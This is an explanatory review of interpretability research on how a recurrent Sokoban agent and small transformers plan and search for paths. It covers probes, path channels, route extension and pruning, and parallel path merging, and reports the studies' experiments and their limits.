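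A second measurement used levels with a dead-end corridor. One box stands next to a target at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but blocks the agent from entering the corridor. For each of four corridor lengths, Bush and colleagues tested the agent on 80 such levels and counted how many thinking steps it needed to solve at least half of them.

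| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Each additional step (three ticks) allows for roughly four more squares of corridor. In the longest corridors, the decoded path starts at the far box and grows back towards the entrance. When the path reaches the entrance, the agent changes its first push and moves the near box out of the way. This is better evidence for backward planning than the pictures alone, because a delay in the agent's behaviour matches a distance in the decoded plan.

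The agent also starts to benefit from extra time at the same stage of training as the arrows appear. Bush and colleagues saved a version of the agent after every million of its first 50 million training steps. The more accurately probes could read the two concepts in a saved version, the more additional levels that version solved when given five thinking steps. However, many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is only modest evidence that one depends on the other.

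### Writing arrows into the memory

If the agent follows the arrows, changing them should change its route. A probe gives each label a vector $w_k$ of 32 numbers, and Bush and colleagues added this vector to the cell state $g_{x,y}$ of a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and a single direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

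| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers wrote only the first arrow of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In their examples, the plan decoded a few steps later contains the long route. This suggests that the arrows are part of the planning process rather than just a record of a decision made elsewhere.

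The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance along the short way can wipe out the arrows there. Their results also varied widely from one set to another. The probe vectors most clearly outperformed the random ones for boxes in layer 3, where they succeeded about 20 times as often.

The first two experiments make the agent play worse than usual, but in a third, Bush and colleagues tried to help it. They used 200 corridor levels that it never solves without thinking steps. Adding a single arrow, either one leading the agent into the corridor or one pushing the near box aside, let it solve levels without those steps. In layer 2, the agent arrow worked very well, but the box arrow did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between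 plans in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and then updates the box routes in layer 3.

### Other tests of the same findings

Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on an agent they trained separately, so their study is a partial replication, although the two teams share an author. They tested single changes of direction at about 24,000 points in standard difficult levels, which is a harder test than using levels built around one choice. They saw an effect only when they used a more precise way of overwriting the agent's memory.

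Changing the box arrow changed the push to match in 49.3% of cases. The network often did not follow arrows that would obviously have ruined the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the agent's arrows, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

Bush and colleagues report success rates above 90% for the agent's path, which seems to contradict this finding, but they had also written "never" along the whole short route. When they left that out, their success rate fell sharply, much more than it did for boxes. Both routes in their levels also led to the same boxes, so the box plan gave no reason to prefer either. In an ordinary level, the agent has to walk to where the next push starts, and a single arrow pointing elsewhere probably conflicts with the rest of the plan. Both studies fit the view that the box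 arrows determine most of the solution.

Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the agent's final output stage, which accepts only boards of the training size, with a simple readout. Without retraining, the three convolutional layers solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training levels in both dimensions. They could follow a long zigzag on boards of up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however much thinking time they had. The rules for laying out a route therefore carry over to new boards, but only for routes up to a certain length.

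Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used the findings of Bush and colleagues to test teams of language-model agents. They gave the teams a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans, without showing them the original results. They had divided these results into 11 findings, and the teams recovered an average of 8.33 over three runs. The teams did best at reading concepts with probes, and they did not discover that the Sokoban agent plans in both directions.

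This adds little as a replication. The teams studied a ready-made agent, Chung is also an author of the original paper, and another language model graded the reports on how closely they matched that paper's findings. The models had no internet access, but the original paper came out in 2025 and could have been in their training data. The missing result on bidirectional planning isn't evidence against bidirectional planning either, since the teams were generally weaker at explaining mechanisms.

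### What a map of arrows leaves out

The arrows show where the agent and boxes will move, but not when. To recover the board after ten moves, one would have to play the arrows out from the present position. A tree search in Sokoban would instead store future boards, each recording where the agent and boxes would be after a given number of moves.

Each square also has only one label per concept, which describes the next event there. If two boxes will cross a square in different directions, the label gives the direction of the first. If the agent will walk through a square three times, the label covers only the next visit.

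The map of box arrows doesn't show the order of pushes either. Suppose a room's only doorway is a target, with one box just outside it and a second box inside the room, next to another target. Each box needs a single push, so the box arrows are the same whichever the agent pushes first. But if the agent pushes the outside box first, that box blocks the doorway and the agent can't reach the other one.

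The agent's own arrows can supply part of what is missing. If the agent is going to walk through the doorway, that square has an approach arrow, which is incompatible with blocking the doorway immediately. The plan changes the same way in the corridor levels, where the decoded path has to reach the entrance before the first push changes.

The two maps don't generally determine a sequence, though. Bush and colleagues point out that the full plan often doesn't show which of several routes the agent will follow next. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that predicted the next box with an F1 score of 74%, but overwriting the information it read changed the agent's behaviour to match in only 5.5% of cases. The agent may decide much of the order as it goes, by starting on whichever route is ready.

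The maps also don't include a score for each plan. The agent replaces routes that can't work, and Bush and colleagues infer from this that it evaluates its plans, but it could replace routes without scoring them. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that the agent stores a value for each plan or holds several complete plans at once, and found no evidence of either. They have low confidence in this negative result, since the agent could be storing values in a form their probe missed.

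## How the Sokoban agent extends, prunes and chooses paths

Probes show which arrows a Sokoban agent holds at each tick, but not how it updates them from one tick to the next. The update rule must be in the network's weights, since the agent applies the same small filters to every square at every tick. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined those filters and worked out how the agent extends routes from both ends, removes blocked routes and chooses between competing ones. Their account also suggests that the earlier search for stored plan values found nothing because the strength of the arrows may itself serve as a value.

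Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later revised the paper and made its claims more cautious. The 2025 abstract describes a "transition model" and something analogous to a "value function". The 2026 version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, calls the algorithm "planning-like", describes the filters as only part of a transition model, and leaves the value function out of the abstract.

They analysed the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for their 2024 study, not the agent that Bush and colleagues probed. It receives the board as a 10 × 10 image, with one coloured pixel per square and walls around the edge. It has about 1.29 million parameters and was trained for two billion steps, eight times as many as the other agent. Both are DRC agents with three layers and three ticks, so their mechanisms are probably similar, but a detail of one network's weights may not hold in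 the other.

### Path channels

Each layer's hidden state holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the grid formed by one of these numbers across all the squares, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and sorted them by what a strong activation on a square seems to mean.

| Group | Meaning of a strong activation on a square | Channels |
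|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The agent is here and is about to move in the channel's direction | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The same information, copied to every square | 4 |
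| Entity | A target is here (in some channels, a box or the agent) | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. For example, six of the box channels stand for "down", and an active square in one of them means that the agent will at some point push a box down from that square. The earlier probes detected much the same arrows by adding up information from several channels.

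The raw channels are messier than this description suggests. Some use negative values where others use positive ones, and many are displaced by a square or two from the board they represent. The researchers corrected for this displacement before interpreting the channels.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from a few simple facts about the level. For the box-movement channels, reconstructions that used both the current board and the agent's future moves had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% for those that used the current board alone. The gap was smaller for the unlabelled channels, 40% against 16%, so they probably also carry some information about future moves.

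### Two boxes on one square

The probes read only the next push from each square, but the network can also store a later one, because it keeps separate short-term and long-term channels for the same direction.

Suppose the agent will push one box right across a square and later push another box down across it. The short-term "right" channel and a long-term "down" channel are both active on that square from early on. The active "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the first push, the "right" activation disappears, the suppression ends, and the "down" activation moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

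The arrow disappears because the board has changed. The filters that detect the agent and the boxes add to the plan a value of the opposite sign, which cancels the move the agent has just made, so the plan gets shorter as the agent carries it out.

The short-term channels best predict box movements over the next ten steps, and the long-term channels best predict later ones. Together, they achieve an area under the ROC curve above 95% for movements up to 50 steps ahead. This is the probability that a channel responds more strongly on a random square where the movement will happen than on a random square where it won't. On most squares no such push ever happens, so a channel could score 95% and still mark quite a few wrong squares.

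### Removing and rewriting the channels

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers removed the long-term memory from groups of channels. They replaced a group's contents with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank memory. The channels could still take part in short calculations but could no longer hold anything built up over many steps.

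| Channels without long-term memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels, and it suggests the path channels matter about four times as much as the others. The percentages appear to be relative falls, since the paper also describes solving nothing as a 100% drop. The unaltered network solves 76.6% of medium levels, so the largest fall would leave it solving about 32%. The 10.5% fall isn't negligible, and the test can't show whether it comes from the unlabelled channels or from the groups with known jobs.

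The researchers also tried to change the agent's action by rewriting channels. They did this on 10,000 moves and counted a move as a success if they could get the agent to take any other action.

| What they rewrote | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next action, local | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
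| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are weak evidence of planning, because those channels are just before the output. For boxes, the new method is only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The probe scores in this comparison are also best-case scores, for which Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three other directions. The improvement is much larger for the agent channels, from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to moves where the agent is pushing a box, because the box channels determine those moves.

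The weights show how the network turns a plan for the boxes into a move. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one of the "agent down" channels copies a "box down" channel and shifts it up by one square. The agent channels then find a route from the agent to the square above the box. The local next-action channels pick out the arrow under the agent, the pooled channels spread it across the board, and the final stage of the network turns it into an action.

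### Growing a route from both ends

A route starts with the encoder, the part of the network that processes the image. The encoder applies two filters in a row with nothing nonlinear between them, so the researchers could combine these with the first filters of each layer into 9 × 9 filters that lead directly from the image to the channels. In a "right" channel, these filters activate squares to the right of a box, which the box would cross if the agent pushed it right, and squares to the left of a target, from which pushes to the right would bring a box to the target.

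The network then joins these fragments using 3 × 3 filters, or kernels, that connect the path channels to each other. Taufeeque and colleagues call them plan extension kernels. If $r_x$ is the activation of a "right" channel on square $x$ of a row, the kernels add roughly

$$w_f\,r_{x-1} + w_b\,r_{x+1}$$

to the same channel on that square. The first term extends a route forwards: a box that moves right from square $x-1$ arrives on $x$ and may continue right. The second extends it backwards: if a push to the right from $x+1$ is part of the plan, the box may have arrived there by a push to the right from $x$.

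Other kernels make turns by passing activation from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. A box that arrives on a square from the left might next go down, so an active "right" arrow on one square also contributes a little to "down" on the next. The weights for turns are smaller than the weights for going straight, so routes tend to turn only when something stops them from continuing straight.

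On their own, the kernels would extend a route past the target and into walls. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values on targets, walls and squares next to boxes. These values cancel the activation that would otherwise spread too far.

The backward kernels are part of the network, so they can't be a side effect of a probe. This makes them much stronger evidence for planning from both ends than the pictures Bush and colleagues drew with their probes.

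The kernels are a limited transition model, though. They encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values encode that walls block it. They don't compute the next board from a complete board and an action. The network processes each box separately and has no single representation of the whole future position.

Each of the three layers has its own path channels and can extend the routes it receives from another layer. Over the three ticks before each action, the layers could in principle extend a route nine times. In the corridor levels, the agent that Bush and colleagues studied gained about four squares per thinking step, some way below that limit.

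The researchers simplified the network's equations to follow activations from one tick to the next. Each layer has a second store, the cell state, but they found that they could fix its remembered part at its average value and still explain most of what the network does. The activation $h$ of a channel on a square is then

$$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $i$ and $o$ lie between −1 and 1, and $j$ lies between 0 and 1. The network computes $i$, $j$ and $o$ by applying kernels to the encoded image, the preceding layer and the same layer's previous activations. Since $i$ and $o$ can be negative, a channel can store evidence against a move as well as for it. Simplifying the network by fixing the cell state in this way at the start of each step lowers performance by about 21%.

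### Erasing a blocked route

A negative value at a wall stops a route there and also travels back along the route, weakening its arrows one after another. This happens because the extension kernels multiply the value on the neighbouring square and pass on the result, so they spread negative values as readily as positive ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate this on a 20 × 20 level they designed for the purpose. A route grows back from the target and reaches a junction, where it can go straight or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the route continues straight until it hits a wall, then turns and hits a second wall. A strong negative value appears at the second wall and spreads back towards the junction. The dead-end branch weakens there, and the other branch takes over. The dead end is visible in the activations at step 5, and by step 9 the plan follows the correct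 route.

The forward kernels erase this segment because it grew backwards from the target, whereas the backward kernels would erase a segment that grew forwards from a box. The network doesn't need a separate backtracking mechanism or a list of junctions to return to, because the unused branch can recover once the competing branch fades.

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the value at the second wall from negative to positive. The plan then ran through the wall, and the network failed to find the correct route. This is convincing evidence that the negative value matters in this level. But this is one constructed level, and the researchers don't report how often routes disappear this way in ordinary play.

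*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes 2023 work at FAR.AI, the organisation behind the Sokoban study, on a simpler network that does something similar in mazes without loops. The network spreads negative values from the dead ends. When every branch that reaches a junction is negative, the junction becomes negative too, and the filling continues until only the path remains. The Sokoban network also has to build routes and choose between several that work.

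### Choosing between two routes

When a box has two usable routes, their first arrows point in different directions from the same square. The network picks one using weights that connect the short-term channels for different directions. Each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others on the same square, so a small lead grows until one arrow remains. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. It doesn't involve the long-term channels, so the network can keep a push planned for later alongside a different push planned for now.

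The researchers built a level in which a box can take two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network's activations within two ticks, with nearly equal strength on the box's square. By the last tick of the second step, "down" was dominant. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active and neither suppressed the other.

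The agent chooses "down" here because a bias in the weights makes the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do, which breaks the tie. The choice doesn't depend on any advantage of going down first.

### An idealised example

This example uses invented numbers and far simpler rules than the network's, but it shows how extension and suppression can together produce a choice. A box can reach a target in five pushes, starting to the right, or in seven, starting downwards. Each route needs one arrow per push. At tick 0, each route has one arrow at the box and one at the target end, and every tick adds an arrow to each of these two chains until they meet.

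On the box's square, the arrows for right and down have strengths $R$ and $D$, which both start at 0.5. At every tick they change to

$$R' = 2R - D + 0.1\,c_R, \qquad D' = 2D - R + 0.1\,c_D$$

where $c_R$ is 1 if the route to the right was already complete at the previous tick and 0 if it wasn't, and $c_D$ is the same for the route downwards. Results above 1 count as 1, and results below 0 count as 0.

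| Tick | Right route (5 arrows needed) | Down route (7 arrows needed) | $R$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5, complete | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7, complete | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

At tick 4, for instance, $R$ is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8. The longer route receives the same bonus as the shorter one, but a tick later, when it is already behind, and no step in the calculation compares their lengths of five and seven.

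If both routes needed five arrows, $R$ and $D$ would always stay equal. Raising the first 2 in the rule for $D$ to 2.1 breaks the tie, and after four ticks $D$ is 1 and $R$ is 0. The increase corresponds to the network's bias towards "down".

A wall on the third square of the route to the right would change the outcome. Suppose the first two squares have arrows of strength 0.5, the wall has a value of −1, and each square adds any negative value on the next square to its own, down to a minimum of −1. At the first tick, the second square falls to −0.5 while the box's square stays at 0.5. At the second tick, the box's square falls to 0. With $R$ at 0, nothing inhibits $D$, and the rule raises it from 0.5 to 1.

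### Why shorter routes usually win

Every step reduces the agent's reward, so shorter routes are better. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent chooses whichever route connects to the target first, and that its path channels don't record length. A shorter route usually connects first because it needs fewer extensions.

As a test, they made the agent take the longer of two routes. A network that compared lengths before choosing would be expected to take the shorter one. In the idealised example, giving the longer route a head start of two ticks would have the same effect, because its seven pushes would be complete at tick 1, one tick before the shorter route, and it would win by the same arithmetic.

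A winding route should also take longer to connect than a straight one with the same number of pushes, because the kernels for turns are weaker than those for straight stretches. Preferring straight routes may be sensible in Sokoban, since the agent has to walk around a box to push it in a new direction.

The same mechanism could explain why the other agent sometimes kept to its old route when Bush and colleagues opened up a shorter one. If an established route suppresses the alternatives, a better route that appears late has to overcome that suppression before the agent will take it.

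The activations are like values to a degree. They carry favourable and unfavourable information along a route, and their size determines which route survives. But they don't estimate how many steps a route will take or how much reward it will bring. They separate routes that connect from routes that fail, and otherwise favour whichever route gained the stronger activation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "sort of a value function" in their conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. That seems about right, though the same slides present the agent as a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that itself pursues a goal.

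The network's final stage outputs an estimate of future reward, which must depend on how many steps remain. The researchers think this stage probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network computes the length of its plan after choosing it and doesn't use that length to choose.

### Larger boards

Taufeeque and colleagues also found why the network fails on large boards. The activations fade as a route gets longer, so the route stops growing after about 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its kernels were just strong enough for those.

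This explanation suggests strengthening the kernels as a remedy. The researchers multiplied all the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. This raised the limit for zigzag corridors from boards of 15 × 15 squares to 25 × 25. The modified network also solved the level with the dead end at 40 × 40, while the original solved it at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix that describes the experiment gives 1.2 and shows a network with a factor of 1.4 stuck in a loop. With larger factors, the plan can get caught in wrong routes that the network no longer erases, while activations elsewhere on the board change chaotically.

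A rough calculation shows why the range of useful factors might be narrow. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of the previous square's activation, so that about 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises the share to 112%, so the activation would grow with distance until it reached the network's upper limit, and a weak or mistaken fragment could become as strong as a good one. The real kernels aren't this uniform, but there would be the same trade-off between carrying activation far and letting it fade.

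The experiment supports the account because the researchers predicted the improvement from a mechanism they had already described. But it doesn't isolate the plan extension kernels, since the change affected every kernel that reads the hidden state. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so something outside those channels must also help maintain a long route.

### Other training runs

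To check whether these findings were peculiar to one network, the researchers trained four more agents of the same design from different random starting points and looked for the same parts. Sorting another 384 channels by hand would have been slow, so they wrote a program that labels channels by how well they predict future moves. On the original network, it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

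Each of the four new networks has 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. All four have short-term and long-term channels, as well as kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards. Most also show the winner-takes-all pattern, in which each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others.

This makes it likely that DRC agents trained on Sokoban generally arrive at a similar solution. But the check compares the structure of the weights and doesn't repeat the experiments on pruning and route choice. It also relies on averages over many kernels, and these averages look tidier than the individual kernels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels that connect "box down" channels in the original network, most did not show the ideal pattern.

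They also followed the winner-takes-all weights through training. These weights are close to zero for most of the first 10 million steps. After about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total, they have the right signs, so that each direction has a positive effect on itself and a negative effect on the others. The measure used here reaches its maximum as soon as the signs are right, however small the effects are, but the effects continue to strengthen for much longer.

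### What the account leaves out

The largest gap in the explanation is the order in which the agent moves the boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, pushes a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels hold a route for each box, and the next-action channels read the arrow on the agent's square, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when or why the agent switches between boxes.

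Some choices of route are also unexplained. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan, which isn't always better. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of equally in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The extension kernels alone don't explain this tendency.

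The 21 unlabeled channels may help steer the routes. The researchers are confident that these channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, but they are sometimes important and seem to matter more in difficult levels. The researchers call them heuristics but cannot say what they compute.

Even for the labelled channels, several of the researchers' notes end in question marks. In one of the 29 combined channels, the value of one square stays constant for the first half of a level and then rises steadily, and the researchers ask in their note whether it tracks the time or the expected reward.

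## Transformers that join path segments in parallel

A Sokoban agent's filters extend a route only a short distance per tick, over many ticks. A transformer can copy information between any two tokens in a single layer, but it has only a fixed number of layers before it outputs an answer. Researchers have trained small transformers to find paths through trees and graphs to learn what they do under this constraint. These tasks have known solutions, so researchers can compare what they find in the activations with the true path.

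### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the edges of a tree, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. It can't have memorised the answers, because it trained on only 150,000 of the roughly 2 × 10²⁰ trees that are possible by the paper's formula.

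When the root has two children, the network has to determine which one leads to the goal before it outputs anything else. It does this by working backwards from the goal. A node in a tree can have two children but only one parent, so the path from the goal back to the root never branches.

Suppose the path is R → A → B → C → G. The input represents each edge as two tokens, the upper node followed by the lower node. In the first layer, the attention head copies the upper node onto the lower node's token, so the token for G in the edge C → G now also contains C. The same head copies the goal to the last position of the input, where the network produces its answer.

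The heads in the following layers, which Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads, all do the same lookup. They find the edge whose lower end is the node most recently added at the last position, and copy the edge's upper end to that position.

| Layer | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | G |
| 2 | C |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | A |
| 5 | R |

The climb has now reached the root, and the network outputs A, the node just below it. It then repeats the climb to choose the node after A. With six layers, it can climb at most five edges.

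To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the account is right, the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, which is B in the example. Its output should then be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where B is two edges above the goal, however much the trees differ otherwise. The researchers made such swaps and calculated

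$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the network's loss after the swap, $L_{\text{model}}$ its normal loss, and $L_{\text{random}}$ the loss from giving every answer the same probability. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm, and 0 means that the network did no better than guessing.

For paths of up to five edges, the score is close to 1, which means that the identity of one node accounts for nearly everything the rest of the network uses from each head. Ordinary patching would have shown only that the head's output matters. Researchers have no comparably complete account of Leela's look-ahead.

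### Spare tokens for longer paths

Many trees in the dataset have paths longer than five edges. In these trees, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using tokens that are otherwise unneeded. Some are commas, and others are node tokens whose content the network has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. Each one comes to represent a node somewhere in the tree, and the deduction heads then climb from that node as they do from the goal.

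The last layers join the path segments. If the last position holds B → C → G and a register token holds A → E → B, the network can copy the register token's segment to the last position to form A → E → B → C → G, moving up two edges in a single step.

The starting nodes for these extra climbs don't depend on the goal, because the edge list comes before the goal in the input and each token can attend only to earlier tokens. Most register positions tend to pick up one particular node label. Position 36, for example, usually picks up node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. The labels are random, so node 6 could be anywhere in the tree, and the path segment built from it may be useless for the problem. A search program would instead choose where to continue based on what it had reached so far.

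A probe can read these pieces from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.8%. The researchers inferred the probe's labels from the attention patterns, so this result mainly confirms that the tokens contain what the attention appears to copy into them.

To test whether the network uses the pieces, they replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The effect therefore begins where the direct climb runs out of layers, as expected if the network needs the extra pieces only beyond that distance. Even on long paths, the network's choice doesn't depend on the register tokens alone.

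### Where the tree network guesses

The network also has a fallback that checks only the children of the current node. In the last two layers, the attention heads read every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they read raises the score of its upper node and lowers the score of its lower node. Suppose that every edge changes these scores by 1 and that every node with children has exactly one:

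| Node | Change as upper end | Change as lower end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with a child of its own | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Child of the current node, a leaf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Node elsewhere, with a child | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Node elsewhere, a leaf | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The heads give the highest score to a child that isn't a leaf, whether or not the goal lies below it, and lower the scores of nodes already on the path. This rule works well on long paths because they leave few nodes for side branches. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, so any wrong turn leads to a leaf unless both remaining nodes are on the same side branch. The network can therefore solve many of the trees with the longest paths without connecting the current node to the goal.

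Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing without changing what the last two layers read from the register tokens and the edges. The network then kept most of its performance at all path lengths. This result fits the three mechanisms they describe, but the test is weaker than the one on short paths because the last two layers could be using what they read in some other way.

The detailed analysis covers one network and one ordering of the edges, from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled edge lists. Since a token can receive information only from the tokens before it, the ordering affects which path segments a register token can join. Preliminary observations suggest that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orderings, with different register tokens.

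### Sets that double in size

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found transformers that can cover more than one edge per layer. The paper used directed graphs without cycles, in which a vertex can have several parents, so working backwards can also lead to forks. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and outputs only the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

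The researchers measured a problem's depth as the number of steps one has to follow from the start to reach the goal or exhaust the other branches. In randomly generated graphs, the depth is usually one or two, and a network trained on them did badly at depths such as five, even though it had seen some examples. Another network, trained on problems in which every depth up to 20 was equally common, was nearly perfect on all the test sets, with graphs of up to 41 vertices.

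According to Saparov and colleagues, the network stores a set of vertices at each vertex's token, namely those that can be reached from it within some number of steps. (It could also work in the other direction and store the vertices that lead to it.) In each layer, attention copies the set from a vertex $u$ at the edge of the set for vertex $v$, and the network combines the two:

$$S_{\text{new}}(v) = S(v) \cup S(u)$$

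On a path of eight edges from $v_0$ to $v_8$, for example, each vertex's set initially extends one edge, so the set for $v_0$ contains $v_0$ and $v_1$.

| Merging layers completed | Set just merged into that of $v_0$ | Reach of $v_0$ | Reach with one edge per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1 edge | 1 edge |
| 1 | $v_1$ to $v_2$ | 2 edges | 2 edges |
| 2 | $v_2$ to $v_4$ | 4 edges | 3 edges |
| 3 | $v_4$ to $v_8$ | 8 edges | 4 edges |

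Three merging layers cover the whole path, while adding one edge per layer would take seven. The third merge works only because the set at $v_4$ has by then grown to reach $v_8$. The network therefore has to build sets at all vertices at once, including those on branches that never reach the goal. It doesn't expand one branch before another, so it needs no frontier from which to choose the next state.

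These sets contain less information than a path. The set for $v_0$ includes $v_8$, but not the route or its length. The sets are enough for the task because the network only has to output a neighbour of the start from which the goal can be reached.

### How the researchers recovered the merges

Brinkmann and colleagues proposed an algorithm and tested it. Saparov and colleagues instead developed a procedure that reconstructs the flow of information through the network for each input:

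1. They change individual attention weights, either to zero or to a large value, and keep those that noticeably affect the output or an important attention weight in the last layer.
2. For each weight they keep, they find out which parts of the input it depends on. They replace each vertex label with an unused one, remove each position's encoding, and check whether the match between the two tokens changes.
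3. Starting from the first layer, they link the operations whose inputs they can already account for, and discard any that don't lead to the output.

They then classify each remaining operation as a merge of the kind described above or a copy from a vertex connected to the start or the goal, and discard any that are neither. They count an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connects every vertex on the path to the final output. They apply this analysis to 100 inputs for each depth, 2,000 in total.

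Path merging explains almost all of the inputs in the trained networks, but not in a network with random weights. The criterion is demanding because a single gap in the chain makes an input fail. However, the researchers discard operations that don't fit, so the result shows only that the merges are present. They acknowledge that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. The random network is also a weak control because it can't solve the task. A better control would be a trained network that solves the same problems in a different way.

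The merges are also less efficient than in the eight-edge example, because the networks often combine smaller sets than the largest ones available. With one layer to read the edges, five layers of perfect doubling would reach 32 edges, beyond the maximum depth of 20, so training doesn't reward making every merge as large as possible. This would explain why a network trained on depths of up to 12 also solved problems of depth 13 and 14, but no deeper ones. A program that repeated the merging rule until the sets stopped growing would have no such depth limit.

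### Larger graphs

Graph size is an obstacle as well as the number of layers. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random initialisations for each size. The share of networks that had learned the task after 236 million examples fell to almost zero as the graphs grew.

On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached a partial solution faster, but their size had no clear relationship to how much training they needed to solve the task fully. A design closer to that of current language models gave the same result.

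This finding concerns what transformers learn, since one with enough layers can represent the merging algorithm for larger graphs. It also depends on the training budget. The network that handled 41 vertices had trained on 883 million examples, so some of the failed networks might have succeeded with more training. Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing scale will not produce robust search, but they tested only small networks and concede that much larger ones might behave differently.

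They also let networks write out their steps, so the networks don't have to find the whole path in one pass. One version uses depth-first search, which follows a branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to try another. The network receives the vertices visited so far as part of its input and predicts the next one. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

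### Shortest paths from distances

A network can also find short paths without building them from pieces. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to 10 nodes. The best model reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs that were not in its training data.

Cohen and colleagues found that the first layer places each edge in an abstract space where edges that are close in the graph also tend to be close. In the second layer, one attention head attends to the edges at the current node and another to the edges at the target. They propose that the network then picks the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target, moves along it, and repeats.

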